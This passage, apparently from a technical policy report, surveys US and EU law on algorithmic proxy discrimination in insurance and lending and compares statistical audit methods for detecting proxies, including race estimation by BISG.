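A claimant who can rely on a model's effects needs less evidence about the model itself at the start of a case. One example is the lawsuit Jacqueline Huskey filed against the insurer State Farm in Illinois in December 2022, summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. She and a second homeowner allege that the software State Farm uses to spot possible fraud is biased against Black customers. They want to represent Black policyholders who had to send extra paperwork, dealt with claims handlers three or more times, or waited over a month for a decision.

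In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the plaintiffs' claims against State Farm under the Fair Housing Act. One section of the act prohibits making a home unavailable, and the plaintiffs had not shown that slower claims handling did so. Another section covers businesses that deal in real-estate transactions, which in her view did not include an insurer. She allowed a third claim, under a section on services connected with housing, because home insurance is closely enough related to buying a home. She also found that the plaintiffs had given enough detail for a disparate-impact claim by citing statistics and linking them to State Farm's algorithms.

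The next step was discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, but the parties could not agree on what to search for. In February 2024 Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani decided that the plaintiffs' request was too broad and that State Farm's proposal was too narrow, because it covered only machine learning and AI, and other algorithms might also be sorting claims. He limited the first phase to any algorithmic tool that separated suspicious or complex claims from simple ones. He noted that the plaintiffs did not know whether such tools existed and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He therefore told the parties to identify the tools first, and postponed the exchange of claims data for the whole group.

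The plaintiffs also sent subpoenas to seven outside companies, including the data firm Verisk and the software company Salesforce. The court paused these in April 2024 while it considered State Farm's objections. In January 2025 it granted State Farm a protective order, though the plaintiffs may ask again, and refused to make State Farm hand over more material. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, more than three years after the case began. No court has yet decided whether the software treats Black customers worse.

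Laquita Oliver and eight other minority applicants sued Navy Federal, a large credit union, in February 2024 after CNN reported racial gaps in its mortgage approvals. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026), they relied on public mortgage data and blamed a partly automated underwriting algorithm. Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because the complaint gave no facts that plausibly showed intent, but she allowed the disparate-impact claims, which depend on effect rather than intent, to continue.

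The appeal concerned whether the plaintiffs could sue as a group. This matters for any case against a model because data on thousands of applicants can show a pattern that one rejected applicant may find hard to show alone. In February 2026 a Fourth Circuit panel agreed with Brinkema that the plaintiffs could not seek damages as a group, because they lived in different states, wanted different loans and had different losses. But it held, by two votes to one, that she had been too early in ruling out a group claim for an injunction, a court order to change the practice. The complaint described a single algorithm that applied to everyone, which raised a common question. Judge Julius Richardson dissented, objecting that the plaintiffs had made only vague allegations about a secret algorithm and that the gaps varied between loan products and minority groups.

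The ruling lets the plaintiffs seek evidence on behalf of everyone the algorithm assessed, but does not address whether Navy Federal discriminated. Public mortgage data usually show that approval rates differ without showing why. To find out, the plaintiffs would need the algorithm's features and the applicants' full files.

### Causation and outside vendors

Even where intent is irrelevant, claimants must show more than a statistical gap. In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court required them to identify a policy of the defendant that caused the gap. For a model with hundreds of features, the outcome may depend on how narrowly a court defines the policy. Claimants can compare the whole algorithm's decisions for different groups, but if they have to name the feature responsible, they need access to the model before they can describe their claim. There may be no single feature to name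 when many weak signals together reveal race. The Fourth Circuit majority accepted the whole algorithm as a common practice at an early stage of the case.

Causation is even harder to establish when one company supplies the score and another makes the decision. The Second Circuit ruled on this problem in February 2026, in a case against CoreLogic, which screened tenants for landlords. Carmen Arroyo had asked her landlord in Connecticut to let her disabled son move in. The landlord refused after CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying criminal record, which was a shoplifting charge that never led to a conviction.

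The trial judge let the housing claims against CoreLogic proceed in 2019 but rejected them in 2023, after a trial. She reasoned that the landlord had chosen which types of record would disqualify an applicant and had made the final decision. The counterargument is that a landlord who receives only the software's conclusion has little left to decide.

The same argument could arise over a malpractice score. The vendor might say it only provides information and the insurer sets the premium, while the insurer might say it cannot inspect the vendor's model. State insurance regulators avoid this problem by holding the insurer responsible for the models it buys.

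### Justification and the actuarial defence

A US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulation, adopted in 2013 and restored in 2023, divides a disparate-impact case under the Fair Housing Act into three stages. The claimant must first prove that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest. If the defendant does so, the claimant can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

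Insurers usually answer with the actuarial defence, that a price matching expected cost is justified by definition. They add that state laws require them to price this way, since most states consider a rate "unfairly discriminatory" if it differs between people with the same risk. The defence works well against a claimant who shows only that one group pays more, but less well against one who proposes an alternative.

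In the earlier example of two districts, the unaware prices were 120 and 230. Customers with the protected trait paid 208 on average and those without it paid 142, a gap of 66. The discrimination-free prices of 150 and 200 would reduce the gap to 30 and still bring in the same total premium. The insurer could object that it would lose 30 on every customer in district B, while a competitor charging 130 in district A could take the customers whose higher premiums cover that loss. Whether the alternative serves the insurer's interest therefore depends on what its competitors are allowed to do. A court deciding one lawsuit cannot impose the same rule on all of them, as a regulator can.

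HUD declined to require that a less discriminatory alternative be as effective as the challenged practice, which helps claimants. But in 2026 it proposed removing its disparate-impact regulation. Claimants could still bring disparate-impact claims without it, because the Supreme Court based *Inclusive Communities* on the Fair Housing Act itself. Judges would then have to decide how much an insurer must prove and how effective an alternative must be.

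Insurers have also sought a general exemption from the HUD regulation. In *PCI v. HUD*, a trade association argued that the regulation would expose ordinary risk-based pricing to constant challenge and that HUD should have exempted such pricing. A federal court in Illinois ruled for HUD in March 2024, accepting its decision to deal with insurers' objections case by case. Insurers have no general exemption under this ruling, but they can still defend a particular rate with actuarial evidence.

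The association also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which leaves most insurance regulation to the states. Under the Act, a general federal statute cannot "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law that regulates insurance. The Supreme Court held in *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999) that a federal law impairs a state law if it directly conflicts with the state law, frustrates a declared state policy or interferes with the state's administrative regime. A federal claim can therefore succeed in one state and fail in another.

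Patrick Ojo, a Black homeowner in Texas, sued Farmers over credit-based pricing of his home insurance. The federal appeals court asked the Texas Supreme Court what state law allowed, and the Texas court answered in 2011 that insurers may use race-neutral credit scores even if they have a racially disparate impact. A federal ban on that impact would have conflicted with the state's permission, so Ojo's claim failed. In Huskey's case, State Farm also argued that the McCarran-Ferguson Act barred the claims. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Judge Kendall rejected the argument but said the answer could change as the litigation developed. State Farm may have a better argument if the plaintiffs challenge a practice that state insurance law specifically permits.

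### New York's insurance circular

Regulators can demand a justification before anyone sues. In July 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter telling insurers how it applies existing law to AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. The department expects insurers to assess these tools before using them and regularly afterwards.

The assessment follows much the same order as HUD's stages, but the insurer must carry out every step. It must check whether the tool has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it must look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it finds one, it must still search for an alternative variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs with less adverse effect. The letter suggests several measures, such as the ratio between two groups' approval rates, but sets no numerical limit.

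Under New York's circular letter on insurance, an insurer should be able to show that outside data do not stand in for a protected trait in a way that leads to unfair or unlawful discrimination, and that the data have a rational and statistically significant relationship with risk. The insurer may not rely on a vendor's assurance alone. This standard is stricter than the actuarial defence because correlation with losses is not enough by itself. The letter gives the state regulator's reading of the law and creates no new right for customers to sue. Colorado, by contrast, has a statute on outside data and a proposal for specific statistical tests.

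### Protection for borrowers, policyholders, patients and doctors

The same proxy can be unlawful in one market and lawful in another. The table shows the main US protections for each group. In most of these markets, a person can also bring a race claim under section 1981, a civil rights statute of 1866 that guarantees equal rights to make contracts. Such a claim requires proof of intent.

| Person scored | Main law | Can effect without intent be enough? |
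|---|---|---|
| Mortgage applicant | Fair Housing Act, credit act, state law | Yes under the Fair Housing Act; no under the 2026 credit rule |
| Applicant for a car loan, personal loan or credit card | Credit act, state law | No under the 2026 credit rule; yes in some states |
| Buyer of home insurance | Fair Housing Act, state insurance law | Yes in some courts, unless state insurance law blocks the claim |
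| Buyer of car or life insurance | State insurance law | Depends on the state |
| Patient | Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, disability law | Disputed |
| Doctor buying malpractice cover | State insurance law | Rarely |

The most specific federal rule for patients covers what the health department calls patient care decision support tools. The department issued it in 2024 under section 1557, which bans discrimination on grounds including race, sex, age and disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, hospitals and other providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their clinical tools use a protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

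The duty to search therefore depends on which inputs a tool uses, so it is a poor way to find proxies. A hospital would have had to examine the care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied because it used age and sex, but a search for a race variable would have found none. The rule's general ban on discrimination still covers tools with no protected inputs. Its specific duties apply only to clinical decisions, so they would not normally cover a model that predicts missed appointments for scheduling.

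It is unclear whether patients can win by showing discriminatory effects alone. Section 1557 relies on older civil rights laws, and courts disagree about how far those laws reach. For disability, the CFPB cites a 2019 Sixth Circuit decision that the Rehabilitation Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, but also a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision that the part of the Americans with Disabilities Act covering public services does. A disabled patient whose opioid-risk score is too high might therefore have a disparate-impact claim in California but not in Ohio.

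Doctors who buy malpractice cover have less protection than most people in the table. The two best-known federal laws deal with credit and housing, so they don't apply to malpractice insurance. State law generally forbids unfairly discriminatory rates, but a rate based on a feature that predicts claims accurately usually passes. Colorado's statute on outside data largely exempts commercial policies, which normally include malpractice cover. New York's circular applies to all insurers authorised there, so it may help doctors insured by one of them.

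A doctor whose insurer charges more because the doctor treats disabled patients might sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The act bars businesses open to the public from denying equal service to someone because of a known association with a disabled person, and also covers criteria that have a discriminatory effect. But it lets insurers classify risks in ways consistent with state law, unless they do so to evade the act. An insurer with sound claims data on patient panels would rely on that exception. The doctor's best reply would be that the data measured who the patients were, and that their illnesses did not explain the extra cost.

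The same score can receive closer scrutiny when a hospital uses it to hire than when an insurer uses it to set premiums. Federal employment law allows disparate-impact claims over race and sex, so a rejected applicant could challenge a cut-off without proving intent to discriminate, which a person charged a higher premium usually could not do. But employment law protects employees and job applicants, and many doctors work in hospitals as independent contractors. Rejected applicants would also have to bring the case themselves, because a 2025 presidential order told federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement.

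A doctor's protection also depends on what kind of company sells the policy. Many doctors buy cover from risk retention groups, which are liability insurers owned by their policyholders. Under the Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986, a group licensed and supervised by one state can sell to members throughout the country. Other states may collect taxes, act against fraud and enforce rules on claims handling, but they generally cannot regulate the group's rates. If a group licensed in Vermont covers a surgeon in New York, New York's circular does not govern the surgeon's premium.

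The rationale for this arrangement is that policyholders own the group and can influence how it sets prices. But ownership does little to protect a minority of members if the majority benefits from the proxy. Doctors with healthier patients may have little reason to vote for a change that raises their own premiums.

### European rules on sex, ethnicity and AI

European law gives less weight to accurate prediction. EU legislation from 2004 allowed insurers to charge men and women different prices if actuarial data supported the difference. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this provision because it could have allowed unequal treatment indefinitely. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to offer new customers the same premiums and benefits regardless of sex.

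That ruling dealt with sex as a feature and left proxies to later guidance. The European Commission's guidelines allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. Car insurers, for example, can still use engine size even though men may drive more powerful cars. This test resembles the actuarial definition, which keeps a feature's own effect on cost. But the guidelines do not explain how to calculate that effect, and an insurer that deletes sex and refits its model may give engine size too much weight.

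EU law also protects some people who do not have the trait. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but within reach elsewhere. A non-Roma shopkeeper in the district complained that she could not read her meter. The Court of Justice held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the measure harmed her along with her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnicity. Her claim resembles that of a customer in district B who does not have the trait but pays more because of the neighbours.

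A claimant who cannot establish direct discrimination under EU law can still claim indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The company must then show that the practice has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The claimant need not prove intent, so whether the proxy came from a manager or a training algorithm matters less than it does under the US credit rule.

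The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers and users that apply before any harm occurs. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess individuals' creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car, home and malpractice insurance are not on the high-risk list. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

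## Which tests can detect a proxy

New York's circular and the EU's AI Act both tell companies to examine their models for bias, but largely leave the choice of test to them. The available tests need different data and can give opposite results for the same model. The earlier two-district example helps compare them because its answer is known. The protected trait adds 100 to a person's cost, and living in B adds 50. The unaware price is 120 in A and 230 in B, and 60 of that 110 gap comes from using the district as a proxy for the trait.

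### Comparing average outcomes

The simplest audit sorts people by group and compares their average prices, approval rates or scores. The auditor needs the outcomes and each person's group, but doesn't need claims data or access to the model. Gen Re, a reinsurer, suggests this approach when only a model's decisions are visible, and recommends comparing the whole distribution of scores or underwriting decisions. Averages alone can hide a difference. For example, if everyone in one group pays $200, while half of the other group pays $100 and half pays $300, the averages are equal.

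A positive result shows that one group fares worse. Gen Re says only that the model might then be using a proxy, and this caution is justified because average prices can differ without any proxy effect, as earlier versions of the two districts showed. Those versions also showed that average prices can be equal even when there is a proxy effect.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, express the group difference as a share of all the variation in prices. If π(X) is the price for someone with features X, and D is the trait, then

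UF(π) = Var(E[π(X) | D]) / Var(π(X))

The result is 0 if all groups pay the same on average and 1 if the price depends only on a person's group. It is 0.36 for the two districts, and it is still 0.36 with the discrimination-free prices of 150 and 200 because people with the trait still live mostly in B.

The researchers applied this measure to a multinational insurer's car policies, which covered 165,511 vehicle-years and five ethnic groups. Ethnic differences accounted for 6.4% of the variation in unaware prices and 5.3% in discrimination-free prices, so most of the difference between groups remained after the researchers removed the proxy effect.

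### Comparing people with the same risk factors

A fairer comparison controls for risk factors that the regulator accepts as legitimate. The auditor fits a regression such as

log P = b₀ + βA + γ₁x₁ + … + γₖxₖ + r

where P is the price, A is 1 for members of the protected group, the x's are the accepted factors and r is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The ratio between the two groups' prices is then e^β. This requires prices, group membership and the accepted factors, but still no access to the model. Huang and Hooker tested the Illinois car insurance quotes this way.

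They also changed what a company must do to pass. An ordinary significance test checks whether the gap could be zero, so a company with a trivial gap fails if there are enough quotes, and one with a large gap may pass if there are few. Under their equivalence test, a company passes only if the data show that the gap lies within a tolerance set in advance. It fails if the gap clearly lies outside that tolerance, and the verdict is "insufficient information" if the estimate is too imprecise to tell.

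All 34 Illinois insurers failed, but for some the result depended on the choice of tolerance. Huang and Hooker required a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 and a gap of less than $18.51 (5% of the average premium). Garrison charged about 9% more in majority-minority postcodes, which was well within the permitted ratio, but it failed because its gap was $34.

The usual formula for the uncertainty of β is also unreliable in these audits. It treats r as random noise, but a pricing model normally returns the same price for the same application, so r is the part of the pricing formula that the auditor's equation misses. The corrected standard errors for the Illinois insurers ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so the usual formula could overstate or understate an estimate's precision.

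A positive result proves that the accepted factors do not explain the gap. The cause could be a proxy or a legitimate factor that the auditor cannot see, as Lynch argued about driving distance. The test can also miss a proxy if the auditor controls for it. Suppose the regulator accepts district as a risk factor. The auditor then compares people within each district, where everyone pays the same, and finds no gap. The insurer passes, even though 60 of the difference between its two prices is a proxy effect. Strong proxies often predict losses well, so regulators may be inclined to accept them.

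An auditor who suspects a particular factor can use the coefficient-shift test, as the FTC did. Huang and Hooker found that the usual formula makes this test far too weak when the data are quotes. Both regressions use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when the auditor subtracts one weight from the other, but the usual formula doesn't account for this. Correcting the formula reduced the standard error by 92% on average and raised the number of insurers with a statistically significant shift from none to all 34.

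With such small standard errors, whether an insurer is flagged depends mainly on how large a shift the auditor will tolerate. The researchers chose a 10% threshold as a matter of judgement. They flagged 16 insurers, including Geico Indemnity with a shift of 10.2%, but not Metropolitan Group, which had a shift of 9.3%.

### Predicting the trait from the features

An auditor can also train a model to predict the trait from the permitted features and test it on people who were not in the training data. This requires data on the features and the trait, but not on prices or claims. A high AUC shows that the features contain information about the trait, but not that the pricing model uses this information or that using it would change anyone's price.

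In one of two case studies, Abootalebi and colleagues predicted sex from eleven rating factors in the records of 172,559 insurance customers. They measured an AUC of 62% on the same records they used to train the model.

A low AUC can also be falsely reassuring, because it averages over everyone. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a trait that adds $100 to cost. For 95% of customers, the features barely predict the trait, but the other 5% share an unusual combination of features, and 90% of them have the trait. The AUC is only about 54%, yet everyone in the small group pays $40 more than the discrimination-free price, including the 10% without the trait.

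### The price gap for each person

To measure the effect on individuals, an auditor can calculate each person's proxy vulnerability, which is the unaware price minus the discrimination-free price. The auditor needs data on claims, features and the trait for the same people, to fit one model of claims with the trait and another without it.

Côté and colleagues did this in a study of Québec car insurance for the Casualty Actuarial Society, treating a low credit score as the protected trait. The average difference over all customers was close to zero. On average, drivers with low scores would pay about $8 a year more than the discrimination-free price, and other drivers about $5 less. Both amounts are small compared with the average annual claim cost of about $190.

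The researchers then used a decision tree to find the customers with the largest differences. The worst affected were drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance, who made up 1.6% of the sample. They would typically pay $70 too much, or 13% of their average losses of $540. About four fifths of them had low credit scores. The rest would pay an average of $63 too much because they resembled people with low scores. Elsewhere, the proxy effect gave customers a discount of at most $23. An audit that reported only averages for the two credit groups would have missed this concentration.

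If the cost models are accurate, a positive gap shows that a person would pay more because of what the features imply about the trait. Claims are rare, and two flexible models trained on the same claims can differ by a few dollars for no meaningful reason. Côté and colleagues did not account for this uncertainty, and they assumed that no unrecorded factor distorted the relationship between the features, the trait and losses.

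The gap compares two prices that the auditor has calculated, which may differ from what the insurer charges. To examine an actual price, Côté and colleagues work out what share of people with the trait it implies:

implied share = (price − cost without the trait) / (cost with the trait − cost without it)

For the unaware prices in the two districts, this gives (120 − 100) / 100 = 20% in A and (230 − 150) / 100 = 80% in B, which match the shares of residents with the trait. The discrimination-free prices give 50% in both. The auditor has to remove profit margins before this calculation. If the insurer added 10% to both unaware prices, the implied shares would be 32% and 103%, which could look like deliberate targeting of people in B.

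### Variance-based measures

A single figure for a whole portfolio makes it easier to compare models. Lindholm and colleagues search for the closest price that is free of proxy discrimination and measure how much of the actual price it fails to explain. With μ(X, d) for the expected cost of someone with features X and trait value d, their measure is

PD(π) = min E[(π(X) − c − Σ_d v_d μ(X, d))²] / Var(π(X))

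The minimum is over a constant c and nonnegative weights v_d that are the same for everyone and add up to at most 1. In the two districts, a price of this form can differ by at most 50 between A and B. The unaware prices differ by 110, so 60 remains unexplained, and PD = (60 / 110)² ≈ 0.30. PD is 0 for the discrimination-free prices.

The auditor needs the prices and an estimate of costs by trait, but does not need to know how the insurer calculated the prices. A regulator could therefore apply the measure to a model it cannot inspect. Not every policy has to record the trait, because researchers have developed neural networks that estimate the costs when only some policies include it.

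In the multinational insurer's data, PD was 0.00277 for the unaware price, so proxy discrimination accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in prices. Lindholm and colleagues still consider the effect substantial after comparing it with deliberate distortions of the model. It was concentrated in one ethnic group, especially among drivers aged about 20. That ethnic group made 36 claims per 100 vehicle-years, compared with 23 to 26 in the other four. As in Québec, the effect on a few people was larger than the small figure for the whole portfolio suggests.

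PD misses proxy effects that make prices more equal. Suppose 60% of people in A and 40% in B had the trait. The unaware prices would be 160 and 190, while the discrimination-free prices would still be 150 and 200. Everyone in A would pay 10 extra because the trait is more common there, but PD would be 0 because a constant and smaller weights can reproduce the gap of 30 between the two unaware prices. PD is also 0 in the earlier version of the example, where everyone pays 180. The researchers argue that a flat price cannot discriminate by proxy because it does not distinguish between customers, but this argument conflicts with their own 2024 definition.

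The measure can also give a false alarm, because it counts any price difference that expected costs do not explain. An insurer that charged more to customers who renewed automatically would have a positive PD, even if automatic renewal were unrelated to the trait.

Miao and Pesenti measure how sensitive a premium is to the distribution of each protected trait separately and of all protected traits together. In their example with two protected traits, the premium was still somewhat sensitive to the traits together after it was adjusted for only one of them, and also after a compromise between the two adjustments. An insurer that checks only for race may therefore miss a proxy for disability.

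### Splitting a feature's effect in two

To find out which feature acts as a proxy, Abootalebi and colleagues separate the two ways in which a feature affects the unaware price. They write the price as a function that takes a person's features twice:

ν(x, x′) = μ(x, 0) + h(x′) × [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

Here x determines the expected costs with and without the trait, while x′ determines h, the estimated probability of having the trait. If both are district A, the price is 120. Changing only x to B raises the price by 50, which is the district's direct effect. Changing only x′ to B raises the price by 60, which is the proxy effect.

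For a numerical feature such as age, the proxy effect is the derivative with respect to x′:

proxy effect of feature i = ∂h(x)/∂xᵢ × [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

The auditor needs a cost model that includes the trait and another model that predicts the trait, so in practice someone must supply claims data that records the trait. Derivatives do not work directly for decision trees, but an auditor can still study how ν changes when only x′ changes.

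One case study used 100,000 car policies with sex as the protected trait. Women's expected costs were about 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men, and older policyholders were slightly less likely to be women. Getting older therefore raised the price a little by making a customer look more likely to be male. At the average share of women, the published weights imply an increase of about 0.09% per year of age. When the researchers made the link between age and sex ten times as strong in simulated data, the proxy effects also grew about tenfold, but age's effect on prices was still mainly direct.

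The other case study used the 172,559 records from which sex was hard to predict. The researchers took 1,000 customers and changed one rating factor at a time. The table shows how much the predicted premium changed, regardless of direction.

| Part of the change | Size relative to the average premium |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, median | 9.6% |
| Proxy effect, median | 0.24% |
| Proxy effect, 95th percentile | 1.11% |

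For one category of one rating factor, the direct and proxy effects moved the price in opposite directions. People in that category made fewer claims, so the direct effect lowered their price. They were also more likely to be women, who claimed about 8% more often than otherwise similar men, so the proxy effect raised the price slightly. The overall change in price would not have shown these opposing effects.

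Abootalebi and colleagues warn against relying only on the ratio of the proxy effect to the direct effect, because a proxy can account for most of a change that is too small to matter. In the car insurance study, they suggest looking more closely at customers for whom the proxy effect is over 20% of the direct effect and another year of age changes the price by more than 1%. They conclude that neither portfolio needs costly changes to its pricing. Both results concern sex, and the researchers do not expect them to hold for other traits or insurers.

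### How importance charts can hide a proxy

Many developers produce bar charts that rank features by importance, and an auditor might check these for possible proxies. A common way to measure importance is to shuffle one feature's values among customers and see how much the predictions worsen. A long bar means the model relies heavily on the feature, but it does not show whether the feature predicts cost directly or by revealing the protected trait.

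A proxy made of many weak features can be almost invisible on such a chart. In the earlier example with 400 independent features, the trait added $100 to cost, and inferring it added $50 to the average price gap between the groups. Suppose the 400 features affect the price only through that inference, the model also uses mileage, and each bar shows how much the price changes when a feature rises by one standard deviation. Each of the 400 bars would be only $1.25, compared with, say, $20 for mileage. But together the 400 features move prices by a standard deviation of about $35, more than mileage does. A chart of the ten most important features would show mileage and nine features that look trivial.

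Correlated features make the ranking even less reliable. If the model can get the same information from income, rent and car value, shuffling any one of them barely worsens its predictions, so all three may have short bars.

An auditor can avoid part of this problem by ranking features only by their contribution to the proxy effect. Lindholm and colleagues did this for the multinational insurer, but different methods still produced different rankings. One feature, which they left unnamed for commercial reasons, ranked first when they considered each feature by itself. A method that included interactions between features gave much more even scores. A third method used Shapley values, which divide a total fairly between contributors. It gave two features negative scores, suggesting that they reduced proxy discrimination and that deleting them could have made it worse. The auditor should therefore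 also test groups of related features together.

### Paired applications

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that differ in one attribute and compares the results. Outsiders can do this if they can get quotes or decisions, and anyone with access to the model can run thousands of pairs. Since nothing else differs, the attribute must have caused any difference in the results. Researchers used this test to show that language models treated otherwise identical mortgage applications differently when the applicant's stated race changed.

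Changing a recorded trait cannot detect a proxy in a model that does not use the trait as an input. If race is not a feature, the original and altered applications give the model the same data and must get the same score. In district B, a customer pays 230 whether the auditor marks the trait as present or absent, because the price already reflects the inference that 80% of residents have it. A developer who reports that changing applicants' race never changed their scores has shown only that the model does not use race directly.

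The auditor can change a suspected proxy instead. ProPublica, for example, compared quotes for the same imaginary teacher in every postcode. But moving a customer from A to B raises even the discrimination-free price by 50, so the test shows only that location affects the price. To identify a proxy effect, the auditor also needs to know how much location changes expected cost. The result is easier to interpret if the attribute, such as a first name, has no plausible connection with losses.

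Paired tests are also poor at detecting proxies that combine many features. In the example with 400 features, the groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations on each one. Changing one feature by that amount changes the price by about 12 cents, while changing all 400 changes it by $50. To construct a pair that differs on all 400, the auditor must know how the groups typically differ, which again requires data on the trait.

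### What different auditors can see

An outsider who sees only quotes can compare average prices, control for public risk factors and run paired tests. These methods usually best support the conclusion that a gap exists and that certain factors do not explain it. Outsiders rarely have data on individual claims, so they cannot estimate how much a protected trait affects cost. They also often know the racial makeup of a neighbourhood but not a customer's race. A model's owner can also influence what an outside auditor sees.

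Huang and Hooker recommend that auditors choose the test, the accepted factors and the tolerance before looking at the data. Auditors should also submit all their quote requests within a short period, in case the insurer updates its model, and record which version produced each price. These steps make it harder for either side to adjust the audit to get the result it wants.

A regulator with access to the model can list its features and run any application through it to find out exactly how the price depends on each feature. To tell whether that dependence reflects cost or the trait, the regulator also needs claims data, which it may be able to demand from the insurer, as Texas did in its study of credit scores.

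An insurer with its own training data is best placed to test for a proxy, because it has the features, the claims and the prices. It usually lacks data on the protected trait, but the multinational insurer in the study by Lindholm and colleagues recorded customers' ethnicity to monitor who was buying insurance, and did not use it for pricing. An insurer that buys a finished score from a vendor may be able to test it only as a single feature.

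### Sample size and medical specialties

The number of quotes an audit needs depends on how close the true gap is to the tolerance. Huang and Hooker estimate it from a small pilot sample:

n ≥ n₀σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / |Δ − d|²

n₀ is the number of quotes in the pilot, σ is the standard error of the pilot's estimate of the gap, Δ is the true gap and d is the tolerance. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model and an 80% chance of correctly passing one, the squared term is about 6.2. Suppose a pilot of 400 quotes has a standard error of $10 and the tolerance is $20. The audit then needs about 1,100 quotes if the true gap is $5, and about 9,900 if the gap is $15.

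Every test that compares prices with expected costs needs data on claims, which are harder to collect than quotes. This seriously limits tests of malpractice insurance, where costs differ so much by specialty that auditors need to compare surgeons with surgeons. Suppose an insurer covers 300 doctors in one surgical specialty, 30 of them from a minority group. Each year 10% of the white surgeons and 15% of the minority surgeons face a claim. That difference is large, but it means only four or five claims a year against minority surgeons. With the same error rates as above, an auditor would need about 11 years of records to detect it. If the rates were 10% and 12%, it would take about 60 years.

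Controlling for patients and procedures would leave even fewer comparable surgeons. Running more imaginary surgeons through the pricing model would not help, because it would produce more prices without adding any claims.

Combining specialties gives the auditor more data, but the combined test is informative only if the proxy works in much the same way in all of them. Opioid prescribing might be a strong proxy for patients' disabilities in pain medicine and a weak one in dermatology, so an average over both would understate its effect in pain medicine. Opposite effects in different specialties could also cancel out. If a specialty is too small to test, the accurate verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass under Huang and Hooker's rules.

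### Which definition each test addresses

None of these tests can prove intent, but each of the other definitions has at least one matching test. The table also lists comparisons that detect unequal outcomes but do not test any definition of a proxy.

| Method | Definition or question it tests | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcomes | Unequal results, the starting point for disparate impact | Outcomes and trait |
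| Comparison after controlling for accepted factors | Unequal results that those factors do not explain | Outcomes, trait and accepted factors |
| Predicting the trait | Correlation with the trait, including through combinations of features | Features and trait |
| Coefficient shift in a model of claims | Usefulness: whether a feature predicts losses partly through the trait | Claims, features and trait |
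| Price gap for each person | Actuarial definition, for individuals | Claims, features and trait |
| PD | Actuarial definition, for a portfolio, except where the proxy makes prices more equal | Prices, features and estimated costs by trait |
| Direct and proxy effects | Actuarial definition, for each feature | Models of cost and of the trait |
| Paired applications that differ in the trait | Direct use of the trait | Ability to submit applications |
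| Paired applications that differ in a suspected proxy | Causal definition, if the analyst has labelled the feature as a proxy | Ability to submit applications |

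## Testing for bias when race is not recorded

Almost every test for a proxy requires the auditor to know who has the protected trait, and for race that information is usually missing. US credit rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages, where federal law requires them to ask. Insurers rarely ask because state laws forbid them to classify risks by race, and many customers would not want to answer. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that rules meant to ensure fairness often restrict the data needed to test for it. Auditors therefore often estimate race from people's names and addresses.

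### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study racial differences in care. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r. P(g | r) is the share of race r's national population that lives in the area. Both usually come from census tables. The denominator sums over every race so that the probabilities add up to 1.

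Suppose a country has 200 million white, 40 million Black and 60 million Hispanic residents, and a customer lives in an area with 1,000 white, 2,000 Black and 600 Hispanic residents. These figures give the following result.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the customer's surname | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Area's residents per million members of the group | 5 | 50 | 10 |
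| Product | 2.75 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Probability (product divided by 23.25) | 12% | 86% | 2% |

The surname alone suggests that the customer is white, but the address makes it much more likely that the customer is Black. If the customer moved to an area with 8,000 white, 400 Black and 600 Hispanic residents, the probability that they are Black would fall to 15%.

A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names. It multiplies each product by P(f | r), the share of people of race r who have first name f. If the customer's first name is three times as common among white people as in the other two groups, the probability that a customer at the original address is Black falls from 86% to 70%.

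Both methods assume that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, for example when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

### One race per person, or probabilities

An auditor can assign each customer their most likely race, but this treats a probability of 51% the same as one of 99%. The auditor can instead keep the probabilities and count each customer towards every group's average in proportion to their probability of belonging to it, or enter the probabilities into a regression of price.

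All three methods can fail when location affects the price. Suppose two areas have equal numbers of customers, all of them Black or white. Black customers make up 60% of one area and 40% of the other, and names give no further information about race. Black customers pay 30 more than white customers in the same area. The table shows the price gap each method would estimate between Black and white customers.

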